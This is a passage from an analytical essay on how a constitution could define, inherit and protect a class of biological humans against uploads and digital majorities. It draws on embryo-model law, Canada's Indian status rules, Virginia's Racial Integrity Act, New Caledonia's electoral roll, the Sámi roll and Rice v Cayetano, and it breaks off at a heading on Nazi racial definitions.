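Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, argue that the boundary is still unclear for partial models. They also describe how a laboratory could delay review by developing placental tissue under one protocol and an artificial uterine lining under another, each exempt from specialised review, and combining them with an embryo model only later. They want researchers to consult the committee when planning such a combination. Gradual brain replacement would pose the same problem for a constitution if officials judged each operation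 separately.

### How three countries classify embryo models

Australia's 2002 statute has the broadest definition of a human embryo. Besides fertilised eggs, it covers any entity with a human genome, even an altered one, that has begun "organised development" by any other process and could reach the primitive-streak stage. In June 2020, scientists at Monash University told the regulator that they had made blastoids from reprogrammed skin cells. They stopped making them in July, and in October the regulator decided that the blastoids were human embryos, according to NHMRC's *Regulation of research involving human embryos and embryo-like structures in Australia* (2023). The scientists received a licence in October 2022.

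In 2023 the regulator reached the opposite conclusion about a gastruloid, a model of a later stage that lacked some of the supporting tissues. NHMRC explains that the gastruloid was not an intact whole with the potential to form all the parts of an embryo. So Australia still relies on roughly the distinction that the ISSCR dropped. It also interprets the 14-day rule as referring to a stage of development rather than a count of days, because models can skip stages.

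The Dutch have repeatedly had to reconsider their definition of an embryo. A 1990s draft of the country's embryo legislation described an embryo as the product of human egg and sperm, but cloning made that description obsolete before the act passed. Parliament instead defined an embryo by its capacity to become a human being. Nobody can ethically test whether an embryo model has that capacity (Tweede Kamer memorandum).

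Under the new bill, a model would count as an embryo if it could "reasonably be expected" to form the same essential functions as an ordinary embryo once its main cell layers had developed. A model that lacked the cells needed for a brain, heart or placenta would not count. Progress Educational Trust reports that the lower house passed the bill and sent it to the Senate. Scientists could create models for research even if the models counted as embryos. The lower house has also approved a separate bill that would let scientists create ordinary embryos for research, according to NL Times' *Dutch MPs approve bill to grow embryos for medical research* (2025).

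British law does not mention embryo models, and lawyers generally assume that current models fall outside it. A voluntary code from 2024 proposes an oversight committee and a register. According to the Progress Educational Trust, the code's supporters were still seeking money for these after the International Society for Stem Cell Research updated its guidelines in 2025.

British courts faced a similar gap with cloned embryos. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and in 2001 a judge held that this left out cloned embryos. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within weeks. In 2003 the House of Lords held that the original act had covered cloned embryos, because Parliament had meant to regulate every live human embryo and had not known that one could be made without fertilisation.

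A court could use the same reasoning to protect a child with a machine-assembled genome whom the drafters of a descent test did not foresee. It could also decide that the drafters would have included uploads if they had known about them. Australia's general clause is safer than relying on a purpose that judges have to infer, because it requires a biological entity and a human genome, and an upload has neither.

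### Brain organoids and animals with human brain cells

Brain organoids are small, brain-like tissues grown from stem cells. The ISSCR guidelines exempt them from specialised review on the ground that there is no biological evidence that they are conscious or feel pain. That passage dates from 2021 and is unchanged in ISSCR (2025), which revised only the parts about embryo models.

The tissue has become more complex since then. In 2025 a team at Stanford University joined four organoids to reproduce the pathway that carries signals such as pain from the skin to the brain. The researchers did not think the joined tissue could feel pain. The Australian company Cortical Labs reported in 2022 that a layer of neurons on a chip had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. In 2025 it began selling a computer that contains living human neurons.

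No country treats such a device as a person. But all of its neurons are human, so it would pass a substrate test that counted neurons, provided a court accepted that it had a mind. A descent test limited to whole organisms would exclude it.

The rules for animals depend mainly on when researchers add the human cells. Under the ISSCR guidelines, researchers who put human neurons in an animal after birth need approval only from an animal research committee with suitable expertise. If they put human stem cells in an animal embryo and transfer it to an animal's uterus, they need specialised review, must stop at intervals to check where the human cells have spread, and may not use apes.

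None of these rules limits the share of an animal's brain cells that can be human. In the Stanford experiment with newborn rats, the human tissue grew to fill about a third of one brain hemisphere, and the animals were still legally laboratory rats.

Mixing cells at the embryo stage has been less successful. In 2021 a team in China and the United States reported adding human cells to 132 monkey embryos, three of which were still alive 19 days after fertilisation. In 2023 researchers in Guangzhou used pig embryos to grow early kidneys made mostly of human cells. They ended the pregnancies within 28 days and found only a few human cells in the brain. This suggests that scientists can direct human cells to one organ, though not yet perfectly.

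These laws and guidelines mostly prevent the births that would be hardest to classify, but they do not define the status of a child born in violation of them. If a woman gave birth to a baby with some animal cells in its brain, a court would probably treat it as a person under the born-alive rule. If a pig gave birth to an animal whose brain was mostly human, the court would have no comparable rule, and the British category would no longer apply because it covers only embryos. A constitution would have to settle both cases in advance. The descent test could include the baby as the child of human parents, and a separate law could protect the animal without giving it a share of the political powers reserved for humans.

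## How protected status could be gained, lost and inherited

A definition fixes who belongs to a protected class on the day it takes effect. After that, membership depends on the rules for inheriting, giving up and regaining status. Nationality law has such rules, and so do laws on indigenous peoples, who are often minorities in states that others govern. Canada's parliament, for example, adopted an inheritance rule under which the protected class could die out even if no living member lost status.

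### Canada's second-generation cut-off

The Indian Act of 1876, which still uses the word "Indian" for members of First Nations, decides who has "Indian status". Status brings benefits such as tax exemption on reserves, extra health cover and help with the cost of higher education. Since April 1985 everyone with status has belonged to one of two categories, named after sections of the Act. Both bring the same benefits, but 6(1) status is easier to pass on:

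- Two parents with status, in either category, have a 6(1) child.
- A 6(1) parent and a parent without status have a 6(2) child.
- A 6(2) parent and a parent without status have a child with no status.

Status therefore ends after two successive generations of parenting with outsiders. Canadians call this the second-generation cut-off.

Suppose Ruth, who has 6(1) status, has two children, Daniel and Leah, with a man who has none. Both children are 6(2). Daniel has a daughter with someone without status, and the daughter gets none. Leah has a son with a 6(2) man. The son is 6(1), so his own children will have status whoever their mother is. A child's status depends on which side of the family the ancestors with status are on, as well as how many there are. Leah's son has two grandparents with status, one on each side. If both were on the same side, he would be only 6(2).

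Indigenous Services Canada's *Rights-Holders Information Kit* shows that siblings can also have different status because of when they were born. If only one parent has status, a child born before 17 April 1985 may have 6(1) status and a younger sibling 6(2) status. The government's reason for the cut-off was that First Nations feared pressure on their resources and an influx of people with no ties to their communities.

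Suppose 1,000 people have 6(1) status, half of each generation have children with outsiders, and every couple has two children. The 500 people with partners inside the class form 250 couples and have 500 children, all 6(1). The other 500 have 1,000 children, all 6(2), so the class grows to 1,500. In the next generation, half of the 6(2) members have children with outsiders. Those 1,000 children get no status, and the class falls to 1,250.

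More generally, let A be the number of 6(1) members, B the number of 6(2) members and p the share who have children with outsiders. The next generation then has (1 − p)(A + B) members with 6(1) status and 2pA with 6(2) status. The class eventually holds steady if p is a half, grows if p is lower and shrinks if p is higher. If p is three quarters, the class eventually loses a quarter of its members every generation.

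Rates of parenting with outsiders differ widely between real communities. In *Re-assessing the Population Impacts of Bill C-31*, a study for the Canadian government, Clatworthy (2004) put the 1999 rate at 22% on reserves, 60% elsewhere and 35% overall. If these rates rose by 20 percentage points over 40 years, as he assumed, the number of people entitled to status would peak at about 1.1 million in the middle of this century and fall to about 770,000 by 2099. The last child with status would be born around the end of the fifth generation.

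Newer official projections look less alarming but end earlier. Indigenous Services Canada's *Demographic projections of the effect of the removal of the second-generation cut-off* gives a medium estimate of 1.32 million people with status in 2066 under the current rules, up from 1.16 million in 2029. If one parent with status were enough to pass it on from 2028, the estimate would be 1.70 million. These numbers are higher than Clatworthy's partly because Parliament has since restored status to more families. But in January 2024, 29% of people with status were registered under section 6(2), which means their children have status only if the other parent also has it.

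When Canada's Parliament introduced the cut-off in 1985, it gave 6(1) status to everyone who already had status, because the government did not want anyone to lose rights. A constitution might contain a non-loss rule, under which nobody can be deprived of protected status against their will. The cut-off would comply with that rule, because it denies status only to people not yet born. To protect later generations, a constitution therefore also needs an entrenched inheritance rule.

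Canada may soon abandon the cut-off. Bill S-2, introduced in the Senate in May 2025, was originally meant to help about 3,500 people whose ancestors had given up status. The Senate then added a one-parent rule, which would let status pass on indefinitely, according to Indigenous Services Canada's *Bill S-2, An Act to amend the Indian Act (new registration entitlements)*. By February 2026, all four opposition parties in the House of Commons supported the change (paNOW, *Opposition parties back changes to status rules in Indian Act*, 2026), but the governing Liberals wanted more consultation. In July, the responsible minister, Mandy Gull-Masty, promised to introduce legislation on the cut-off by the end of the year (Murray, *ISC Minister Pushing to curb Second-Generation Cut-Off Legislation*, 2026). On 22 October, Liberal members of the committee studying S-2 voted against starting its clause-by-clause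 review, according to UBCIC's *Carney Government Regresses on Women's Rights* (2026), a press release from a group of chiefs who support the bill.

### Blood quantum and lineal descent

Tribes in the United States set their own membership rules. Many require a minimum blood quantum, which is the fraction of a person's ancestry that comes from the tribe. A child's fraction is the average of its parents', so a child with one parent from outside the tribe has half the other parent's fraction. The Navajo Nation requires one quarter. The Cherokee Nation instead accepts anyone descended from a person listed as Cherokee on the Dawes Rolls, which federal officials compiled around 1900.

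Many tribes count only their own blood when calculating a person's fraction of tribal ancestry. Someone whose four grandparents came from four different tribes could be entirely Native American but only one quarter of each tribe. The fractions also depend on what officials wrote on an old list, sometimes after judging people by their appearance. In 2019 the Red Lake Band of Chippewa in Minnesota decided to treat everyone on its 1958 list as full-blooded, which raised their descendants' fractions. A hostile government could similarly lower people's fractions by changing the records, without changing the legal minimum.

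First Nations in Canada can adopt membership rules separate from federal status. *Indian Registration, Membership, and Population Change in First Nations Communities* (Clatworthy, 2007) classified the rules of 609 First Nations. Of these, 84 required one parent to be a member, 64 required both, and 26 used blood quantum. The rest followed the federal rules or an equivalent.

The table applies four rules to the earlier example, in which 1,000 people start with full status, half of each generation have children with outsiders, and every couple has two children.

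| Rule | Children in the class | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parent, or lineal descent | 1,500 | 2,250 | 3,375 |
| Blood quantum of one quarter | 1,500 | 2,250 | 2,375 |
| Canada's cut-off | 1,500 | 1,250 | 1,375 |
| Two parents | 500 | 250 | 125 |

Blood quantum excludes nobody until the great-grandchildren, so a government could adopt it with little protest from the people alive at the time. But when two people with a quarter of tribal ancestry have a child, the child also has a quarter, and that child's own children with an outside partner would fall below the limit. In Canada, by contrast, two 6(2) parents have a 6(1) child, who can pass on status even with an outside partner.

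### The children of enhanced people

Software has no eggs or sperm, so if the law protected only those it defined as biological humans, most parents outside the protected class would be people the law had excluded. Suppose a court excluded the 10% of people with the most heavily edited genomes, and everyone chose partners without regard to status. If a child needed two protected parents to qualify, 81% of the next generation would be protected, then 66% of the second and 43% of the third.

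If one parent were enough, 99% of the children and nearly all of the grandchildren would belong. This rule would largely undo the court's decision within a generation, although the people the court had excluded would remain excluded. Canada's cut-off would also do little harm here, because few people would have an excluded partner two generations in a row. It does much more harm to a small group surrounded by outsiders, and unedited people might become such a group if most parents chose to edit their embryos.

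A one-parent rule also makes missing records less harmful. Clatworthy counted nearly 37,500 Canadian children born between 1985 and 1999 whose mothers had 6(1) status and whose fathers were not named. Officials treated the fathers as outsiders, so the children got only 6(2) status. Since 2017 the law has required officials to draw every reasonable inference in the applicant's favour. If the mother's status were enough, officials would not need to ask about the father.

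The main objection to a one-parent rule is that it would admit the child of a member and a re-embodied upload. That risk seems small, because such a child would take nine months to be born and many years to grow up, like any other.

### Giving up status for ordinary rights

Until 1960, most people with Indian status had to give it up to vote in Canadian federal elections. The law called giving up status "enfranchisement". Indigenous Services Canada acknowledges that, for a time, it was one of the only ways for them to obtain the rights of Canadian citizens. When a man enfranchised, his wife and minor children lost their status too.

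Officials also enfranchised people who had not applied, ending their Indian status. Before September 1951, someone could lose status for earning a university degree, joining the clergy or living abroad for five years without permission. The government treated success in the wider society as proof that a person was no longer an Indian.

A hostile majority could use both methods against biological humans. It could treat a memory implant the way Canadian officials treated a degree, as evidence that someone had left the class. A non-loss rule would forbid this, but the majority could also reserve good jobs, medical treatment or the vote in general elections for people who renounced their protection. The rule would not prevent that, because everyone who left would have formally agreed to leave. The constitution would also have to bar the state from making any ordinary right or benefit conditional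 on giving up status, and ensure that one person's exit never affected their family.

Enfranchisement still affects families. Parliament restored status to enfranchised people in 1985, but their descendants could not pass it on as easily as other people's descendants could. In August 2025 the Supreme Court of British Columbia ordered a remedy, which took effect in June 2026 and covers only people with a sufficient connection to that province. Indigenous Services Canada is holding other families' applications until Bill S-2 passes or the department can say how it will handle them. The bill would also let people remove their names from the register.

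### Women who married out

From 1869 to 1985, a woman in Canada with Indian status lost it if she married a man without it, while a man with status kept his and his wife gained it. The Canadian government reported that between 1965 and 1978, an average of 510 women with status each year married men without it, and 448 men with status married women without it. The law therefore took status from about as many women born into First Nations as it gave to women from outside.

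Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman from the Tobique Reserve in New Brunswick, lost her status when she married in 1970. After the marriage ended, she returned to the reserve with her children but had no legal right to stay. The band council gave people with status priority for new housing. She complained to the UN committee that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

In *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), a case before the UN Human Rights Committee, Canada argued that it needed to define who held status because First Nations had special privileges, above all the right to occupy reserve land. It added that in the farming societies of the nineteenth century, outside men had seemed a greater threat to that land than outside women. The committee could not rule on Lovelace's loss of status itself, because the covenant had bound Canada only since 1976, but it could consider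 the continuing effects.

Article 27 of the covenant protects the right of people "belonging" to a minority to enjoy their culture with other members. The committee refused to let Canadian law decide who belonged. It held that someone born and raised on a reserve who had kept ties with the community and wanted to maintain them would normally belong. According to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups, the committee found that keeping Lovelace off the reserve was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the group's identity, and that Canada had violated Article 27.

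A constitution could copy this by giving an outside court its own definition of the protected class, so that a national majority could not settle the matter by rewriting a statute. But the committee had no power to enforce its view. Canada changed the law four years after the decision, and it had told the committee before the decision that it intended to. In *Boomerang or Backfire?*, Robinson questions the usual account of the case's influence.

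By the end of 1999, about 114,700 of nearly 219,000 applicants had gained or regained status under the 1985 reforms. Many were children of women who had married out, registering for the first time. Two thirds of those still alive had only 6(2) status. Clatworthy illustrates the result with a brother and sister who both married outsiders before 1985. The brother's children were 6(1) and the sister's were 6(2), so her line could lose status with her grandchildren, a generation earlier than his. Treating the two lines alike took several court cases and two more acts of Parliament, the last fully in force in 2019.

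### Renunciation and statelessness

Nationality law is more cautious about letting people lose their status. The United Nations' *Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness* (1961) has 80 parties. If their law allows people to renounce their nationality, renunciation takes effect only if the person has or acquires another. When someone loses their nationality, their spouse or child can lose theirs as a result only if that spouse or child has another. According to UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, the convention also generally prohibits states from depriving people of citizenship if that would make them stateless, with exceptions such as citizenship obtained by fraud. The United States has not joined, and it lets citizens renounce even if they have no other nationality.

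At the United Nations conference that drafted the convention, Canada's delegate said that renouncing Canadian nationality had no effect unless the person acquired another. The conference first met in 1959, when Canada still required most people with Indian status to give it up before they could vote.

A protected class could adopt the same principle, so that nobody could leave without equal protection from another source. But a hostile majority could create a substitute by ordinary statute, perhaps a "general citizenship" with the same rights, and repeal it once enough people had moved across. To prevent this, the substitute would have to be as hard to amend as the original protection.

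Separating the guarantees from the political powers would be simpler. Members could decline to use a reserved vote or seat, but could not sign away the right to life or a fair trial. Some people might resent being unable to leave the protected class completely, for example because they saw it as an insult to digital minds, but they could live as they liked and would only be keeping rights they did not want.

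### When a member uploads

Under present law, a member who died in a destructive brain scan would lose their status, but a constitution could let the upload keep it, suspend it until the upload returned to a living body, or end it for good.

Letting uploads keep their status would change the makeup of the protected class even if nobody copied them. In a stable class of 10 million people who each live for 80 years, 125,000 die every year. If half of them uploaded when they died, and uploads never died, uploads would make up half of the class after 160 years. If uploads were copied, they could reach that share within months.

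If protected status were suspended as a compromise, dormant memberships would accumulate. A majority that controlled the laboratories could put thousands of sympathetic uploads into bodies shortly before an important vote. Nobody would know whether a suspended member's heirs could safely spend their inheritance.

Ending the status avoids these problems, but people who sincerely believe they will survive a scan would lose their legal status by making a personal choice, as the women who married out did. This rule would also give a hostile majority a reason to encourage uploading, since every scan would shrink the protected class. The majority could offer uploads free housing on its servers while letting hospitals decline. A ban on rewarding people for giving up status would have to cover uploading too.

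Even so, ending the status is the safest of the three options for a class meant to protect living bodies. A separate law could give uploads rights, including a right not to be deleted, without counting them as biological humans.

### Two versions at once

If a scan did no harm, the original and the upload would exist together, and both would remember being admitted to the class. The constitution would have to say which of them held the status. Each answer gives somebody an incentive:

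| Who holds the status | What the rule invites |
|---|---|
| Every version | Copying people to gain votes |
| No version | Scanning opponents in secret to strip them of protection |
| All versions jointly | Making enough copies to outvote the original |
| The version that officials choose | Choosing whichever is more obedient |
| The original living body | Pressure on people to replace their bodies |

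The last rule is by far the safest. The original keeps everything, no matter what anyone does with the scan, and an official only has to establish which body has been alive all along. An upload whose original dies the next day is no worse off than one made by a destructive scan, though the rule seems unfair to that upload.

### Returning to a living body

A re-embodied upload might ask for its old status back. Canada's experience with Indian status shows how hard it is to decide who may regain status when the records are poor. In *An Assessment of the Population Impacts of Select Hypothetical Amendments* (2017), Clatworthy estimated how many people would gain status if Parliament extended it to all descendants, born before April 1985, of people who had ever been entitled to it. The official register suggested about 87,000, while a national survey suggested between 744,000 and 1.24 million.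 The register dated from 1951 and left out many people whom officials had removed earlier, along with their descendants.

Better records would not settle which upload holds a dead person's membership, because a laboratory could write the same woman's memories into five bodies, and all five would sincerely claim to be her. Recognising only the first to apply would make people race to create an upload, while recognising all five would turn her one membership into five.

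An upload that returns to a biological body may not need its old status back. If the descent test admits clones, a body grown from a member's cells qualifies as a new member. The constitution could treat that person as born on the day the body left the machine. They would have the right to life immediately but could not vote for eighteen years, which would prevent anyone from growing bodies to win the next election. The dead person's property and offices would stay with whoever had received them. These rules would be hard on someone with sixty years of memories, though waiting to vote is much less serious than losing protection.

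The timing of the memory transfer would also matter, because a grown body with a working brain might be conscious before a laboratory wrote any memories to it. If leaving the machine counts as birth, overwriting the brain after that could amount to killing a member of the protected class. Laboratories would avoid this by overwriting the brain earlier, when there would be no legal victim. A constitution that admitted re-embodied uploads would therefore need a separate ban on growing a brain in order to replace its mind.

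## How a majority can shrink or dilute a protected class

Canada's second-generation cut-off can empty a protected class over several generations without repealing any of its members' rights. A hostile majority has other ways to get the same result. The value of an entrenched right depends on its wording, but also on who holds it, how they prove it and how many others share it. Constitutions often leave the last three to ordinary statutes, courts and officials.

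### Six methods

1. Redefine the class in lower law. A legislature can do this by statute, a minister by decree and a court by interpretation. The German government, for example, defined who was a Jew in a decree of November 1935.
2. Demand harder proof. Registrars and other officials can do this without a vote, by refusing documents they used to accept. Several states have taken citizenship from large groups by changing the definition or the proof.
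3. Let status lapse by inheritance. A legislature has to act only once, and members' choice of partners does the rest.
4. Reward exit. Anyone who controls something people need can do this, including governments, employers and hospitals.
5. Admit outsiders. Legislatures and courts can open the class directly. If residence or birth brings membership, so can whoever controls migration or the laboratories that grow bodies.
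6. Extend the right to everyone. A legislature or court can do this in the name of equality. The original members keep the right but lose any advantage it gave them.

Removing people from the class threatens all their rights, including the right to life. Adding people mainly threatens rights that are worth less when more people share them, such as voting rights and claims to reserved seats, land and money. The right to a fair trial doesn't lose value when more people have it, as long as there are enough courts.

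### Virginia's Racial Integrity Act

Demanding stricter proof is the hardest of these methods to notice because officials apply it to one file at a time. In Virginia, one official used it to remove almost an entire people from the records.

Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 banned marriage between white and non-white people and set up certificates of each person's race. A white person could have "no trace whatsoever" of other ancestry, except that people who were one sixteenth American Indian or less, and otherwise white, still counted as white. Legislators included this exception because some of the state's leading families claimed descent from Pocahontas, a Powhatan woman who married an English colonist in 1614.

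The act left the category "Indian" in place, but Walter Plecker, who ran the state's Bureau of Vital Statistics from 1912 to 1946, believed that Virginia's Indians all had some Black ancestry and were therefore "colored", which put them under the segregation laws. His office changed entries, wrote warnings on the backs of older birth certificates and pressed midwives and clerks to stop recording anyone as Indian. In 1943 he sent local officials a list, by county, of the surnames of families he suspected of claiming to be Indian or white.

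The US Supreme Court struck down the marriage ban in 1967, but the false records remained. Tribes that apply for federal recognition generally have to document their continuous existence, and Plecker had spent decades corrupting the documents. Virginia agreed in 1997 to correct birth certificates for free, and six of its tribes gained federal recognition in 2018 through a special act of Congress. An official with similar power over a register of biological humans could record implant users as machines, and under a descent test their children might be misclassified too.

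### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a protected class has N original members, M newcomers join, and everyone has one vote. The original members then hold this share of the votes:

N / (N + M)

The original members lose their majority when the number of newcomers (M) reaches their own (N), and their share falls to one third when M reaches 2N. Many constitutions require a two-thirds vote for an amendment, so the original members can block any amendment by voting together while their share is above one third. Once it falls to one third, the newcomers can pass an amendment without them.

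The table applies this to re-embodied uploads joining a class of eight billion people.

| Newcomers | Original members' share | What the newcomers can do |
|---|---|---|
| 320 million | 96% | Tie a vote on which the original members split 52 to 48 |
| 8 billion | 50% | Block anything that needs a majority |
| 16 billion | 33% | Pass amendments that need two thirds |
| 24 billion | 25% | Pass amendments that need three quarters |

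Growing bodies in laboratories would be a slow way to form a majority. At 130 million a year, roughly the number of babies born worldwide, laboratories would need about 62 years to produce eight billion, ignoring births and deaths among the original members. But they would produce 320 million, or 4 percent of that number, in two and a half years. Newcomers who voted together could therefore decide close votes long before they approached a majority, and much sooner in a single small country.

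Faster growth would also leave little time between the later thresholds. If laboratories doubled their output every year, the total would pass sixteen billion about a year after it passed eight billion. The difficulty of feeding and housing so many people would probably slow the growth. The eighteen-year wait to vote would help more, because the original members could respond while they still had enough votes to do so.

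The formula assumes that everyone votes. If all of the newcomers voted but only half of the original members did, every threshold in the table would fall by half.

### New Caledonia's restricted roll

Migration can dilute an electorate in the same way. The Kanak, the indigenous people of New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, are now about 41% of its population. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote to a colleague that an indigenous nationalist movement could be avoided in the long run only if people from outside the Pacific became a majority in the territory. He recommended encouraging French citizens to move there.

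After years of violence in the 1980s, the French government and New Caledonia's main parties negotiated a settlement. Part of it, the Nouméa Accord of 1998, restricted voting for the three provincial assemblies and the Congress, the territory's legislature, to people with long-standing ties there. France's Constitutional Council at first interpreted this to mean that newcomers could vote after ten years. A 2007 constitutional amendment froze the roll, so people who arrived after November 1998 could never join it.

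The European Court of Human Rights had already considered the ten-year wait in *Py v France* (2005). Benoît Py, a French citizen, had moved to New Caledonia in 1995 to teach at its university and could not vote for the territory's Congress. The court found no violation. It accepted that the territory's history justified an unusually long residence requirement, which had helped to end a bloody conflict, and noted that the arrangements were transitional. This reasoning supports a permanent bar much less than it supports a wait.

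The case for the excluded has grown stronger with time. In New Caledonia, people who could vote in national elections but not provincial ones made up 7.46% of the general roll in 1999 and 19.28% in 2023, according to government figures in a French Senate committee's summary, *Intégration des natifs au corps électoral provincial de Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). Some were born in the territory and had never lived anywhere else.

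The case for the Kanak is that they had accepted a compromise on independence partly in exchange for a closed electoral roll. Non-Kanak residents who arrived early enough are also on the roll, so the margins are small. In the 2020 independence referendum, which used a slightly different restricted roll, the side for staying French won by just under 10,000 votes.

In 2024 the French government proposed a constitutional amendment to admit anyone with ten years' residence to New Caledonia's provincial electorate. Riots broke out that May as the National Assembly debated it, and fourteen people died. Emmanuel Tjibaou, a pro-independence member of parliament, later told an Assembly committee that the bill had triggered the uprising and that dialogue could have prevented it. The government dropped the proposal.

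The Constitutional Council confirmed in September 2025 that the restricted roll was constitutional, according to a statement from Sénateurs CRCE (2025), a left-wing group in the French Senate. Meanwhile, the government had reached an agreement at Bougival, near Paris, to create a State of New Caledonia within the French constitution, with its own nationality and a new electorate. The FLNKS, the main pro-independence alliance, rejected a follow-up agreement in January 2026, according to PINA's *Pro-independence FLNKS ‘unequivocally’ reject latest agreement for New Caledonia* (2026). On 2 April 2026 the National Assembly voted down the constitutional amendment that would have carried out both agreements.

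Seven weeks later, Parliament enlarged the roll anyway through an organic law, which ranks above an ordinary statute but below the constitution. France's Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had suggested in 2023 that an organic law could correct distortions caused by the freeze. The new law admitted about 10,575 people born in the territory, and the Constitutional Council upheld it on 28 May.

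This change was far more widely accepted than the 2024 proposal. Tjibaou told the committee that the FLNKS had already agreed to it. The Senate committee also found broad local support, though only 25 of the Congress's 54 members voted for it. A proposal to admit voters' spouses was more divisive, and Parliament left them out. Still, Parliament had changed an electorate that the constitution supposedly fixed, without amending the constitution, and a majority with worse intentions could do the same.

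Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) reports that the new voters joined about 181,000 existing ones. By the dilution formula, the existing voters kept 94.5% of the roll. Some 4,145 of the new voters came under customary civil law, which applies to Kanak people, so a freeze meant to protect the Kanak had also shut out thousands of them. One new voter told Les Nouvelles calédoniennes that they shouted for joy when they found their name on the list (*Provinciales*, 2026).

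Parties that want New Caledonia to remain French gained votes in the election on 28 June, but turnout was low and the Congress remained balanced (Maclellan 2026, *Loyalist surge in New Caledonia, but Congress remains balanced*). In July those parties gained a majority through a pact with a smaller party, Éveil océanien. Voters new to the roll probably explain little of this shift, since they made up only about 5% of it and many were Kanak.

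The parties have decided not to resume talks on the territory's future before the French presidential term ends in 2027. The overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, accepted this in November but said the organic law might change in the meantime, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026).

### The Sámi Parliament's roll in Finland

In Finland, the disagreement was over whether the Sámi's own institution or a national court should decide who counted as Sámi. The Sámi are an indigenous people of northern Europe. Since 1996, those in Finland have elected a 21-member Sámi Parliament, which manages their cultural autonomy and negotiates with the government.

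Under the 1995 act that created it, voters had to consider themselves Sámi and meet one of three further conditions:

- they, a parent or a grandparent had learned Sámi as a first language;
- they descended from someone listed as a Lapp, an old word for Sámi, in a land, tax or population register;
- a parent was, or could have been, on the electoral roll.

In 2015 Finland's Supreme Administrative Court ordered the Sámi Parliament to add 93 people it had rejected to its electoral roll. In most of these cases the court did not require the applicants to meet any of the three conditions. It assessed their cases as a whole and gave great weight to how strongly they identified as Sámi.

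The roll had about 5,500 names, so the 93 newcomers diluted it by less than 2%. Sámi leaders worried more about the precedent, since the newcomers' children could qualify through their parents and other applicants could use the same reasoning. They also objected to the register condition because some registers recorded how a family lived and paid tax, which did not always match its ethnic origin, and because one listed ancestor could have a great many descendants after two or three centuries.

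The applicants also had a serious case. Finnish schools had long discouraged the Sámi languages, so a family might have stopped speaking Sámi because of state policy. A strict language test then excludes that family's descendants for a loss the state helped to cause. An institution that controls its own electoral roll can also keep out its opponents.

Tiina Sanila-Aikio, then president of the Sámi Parliament, and a group of other Sámi complained to the UN Human Rights Committee. In 2019 the committee found that Finland had violated their political rights, read together with their rights as a minority, because the court had overridden the Sámi Parliament without reasonable and objective grounds. As in Lovelace's case, the committee refused to leave membership entirely to the state, but this time it sided with a group that wanted to keep people out.

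In 2025 the Finnish parliament passed a reform that narrows the class by removing the register condition and widens it by extending the language condition to great-grandparents. The reform also creates a separate appeals board for disputes over the roll. It seems a reasonable compromise, although people who can trace their Sámi ancestry only through the registers lose their main argument for inclusion.

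### Rice v Cayetano

In Hawaii, a court opened a protected electorate much further. American and European residents overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893 with the help of US marines, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. In 1978 Hawaii's voters amended the state constitution to create the Office of Hawaiian Affairs, which funds programmes for indigenous Hawaiians, partly with money from land that had belonged to the Hawaiian crown and government. Only descendants of people who lived in the islands before Captain Cook arrived in 1778 could vote for the office's nine trustees.

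Harold Rice, a rancher whose family had lived in Hawaii since the nineteenth century, applied to vote for the trustees of the state's Office of Hawaiian Affairs. He was refused because he was not descended from the people living in the islands in 1778. In *Rice v Cayetano* (2000) the US Supreme Court ruled for him by seven votes to two. The Fifteenth Amendment forbids the states to deny anyone the vote because of race, and the court held that "ancestry can be a proxy for race".

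Hawaii compared the election to those of American Indian tribes, which can limit voting to their members. The court replied that the Office of Hawaiian Affairs was a state agency, so its elections were state elections. Hawaii also argued that the voters were the people for whom the trustees managed the money, but the court did not think this could justify a racial restriction.

A strong principle supports Rice's side. A state that may reserve one public election for people of a certain ancestry might reserve others, and southern states had used grandfather clauses to keep Black citizens from voting. Justice Stevens, dissenting, answered that the Fifteenth Amendment was never meant to stop a state from making amends to a dispossessed people. In his view, letting them choose the trustees of their own assets restored a little of the self-government they had lost.

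Every registered voter in Hawaii can now vote for the trustees. Indigenous Hawaiians, including those of mixed ancestry, were about a fifth of the state's population in 2000, so they went from being the whole electorate to a minority of it. The programmes still serve them, but other voters can outvote them on who runs the programmes. In 2019 a federal appeals court relied on *Rice* to strike down a similar restriction on a planned vote about Guam's political future.

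The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, was meant to protect Black men from hostile white majorities, but a court used it here to remove a minority's control of an election. A descent test for biological humans is also an ancestry test, so a digital majority could challenge it under any general ban on discrimination. The constitution would have to state that the ban does not apply to the powers it reserves for the protected class.

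### Extending a right and weakening it

The sixth method can also weaken a right that does not depend on numbers. *Law's Shifting Circles* (Leshem, 2026) challenges the popular account that American law protects an ever wider circle of beings. Lawmakers once treated sacred objects, flags and corpses as deserving protection partly for their own sake, and have since withdrawn much of that protection. Leshem thinks the popular account is largely right about human beings, so this history is weak evidence that humans will lose their status, but it is a reason not to assume that legal protection is permanent.

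Leshem also distinguishes between the kinds of beings the law protects, the number of individuals it protects and the weight it gives them. One can grow while another shrinks. American cruelty laws covered more kinds of animals from the nineteenth century on, but factory farming later left billions of animals with little protection. Leshem cites critics of American prisons who similarly argue that the law came to recognise Black Americans as equals but weakened the rights of defendants and prisoners.

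Leshem disagrees with advocates who think it is always safest to include a being whose status is uncertain, because inclusion can seriously harm others. Leshem suggests that admitting sentient AI to the status humans now have might "eviscerate" that status.

Extending the right to life to digital minds could dilute the protection it gives biological humans. Courts would have to decide whether deleting a digital mind was killing when a backup existed. They might reasonably hold that restoring the backup repaired most of the harm. But if they applied that rule equally to everyone, killing a person whose brain had been scanned could become a matter for compensation.

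## The Nazi definition of Jews and people of mixed descent

Between 1933 and 1945 the German government decided who counted as a Jew mainly through decrees and administrative practice, so it could change the definition without passing a new law. It used the definition to persecute people, who lost their rights and eventually their lives, whereas a legal definition of biological humans would protect the people it covered. The Nazi case is relevant only for its method, because a hostile majority could use similar rules, proofs and exemptions to exclude people from protection.

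### The one-grandparent rule of 1933

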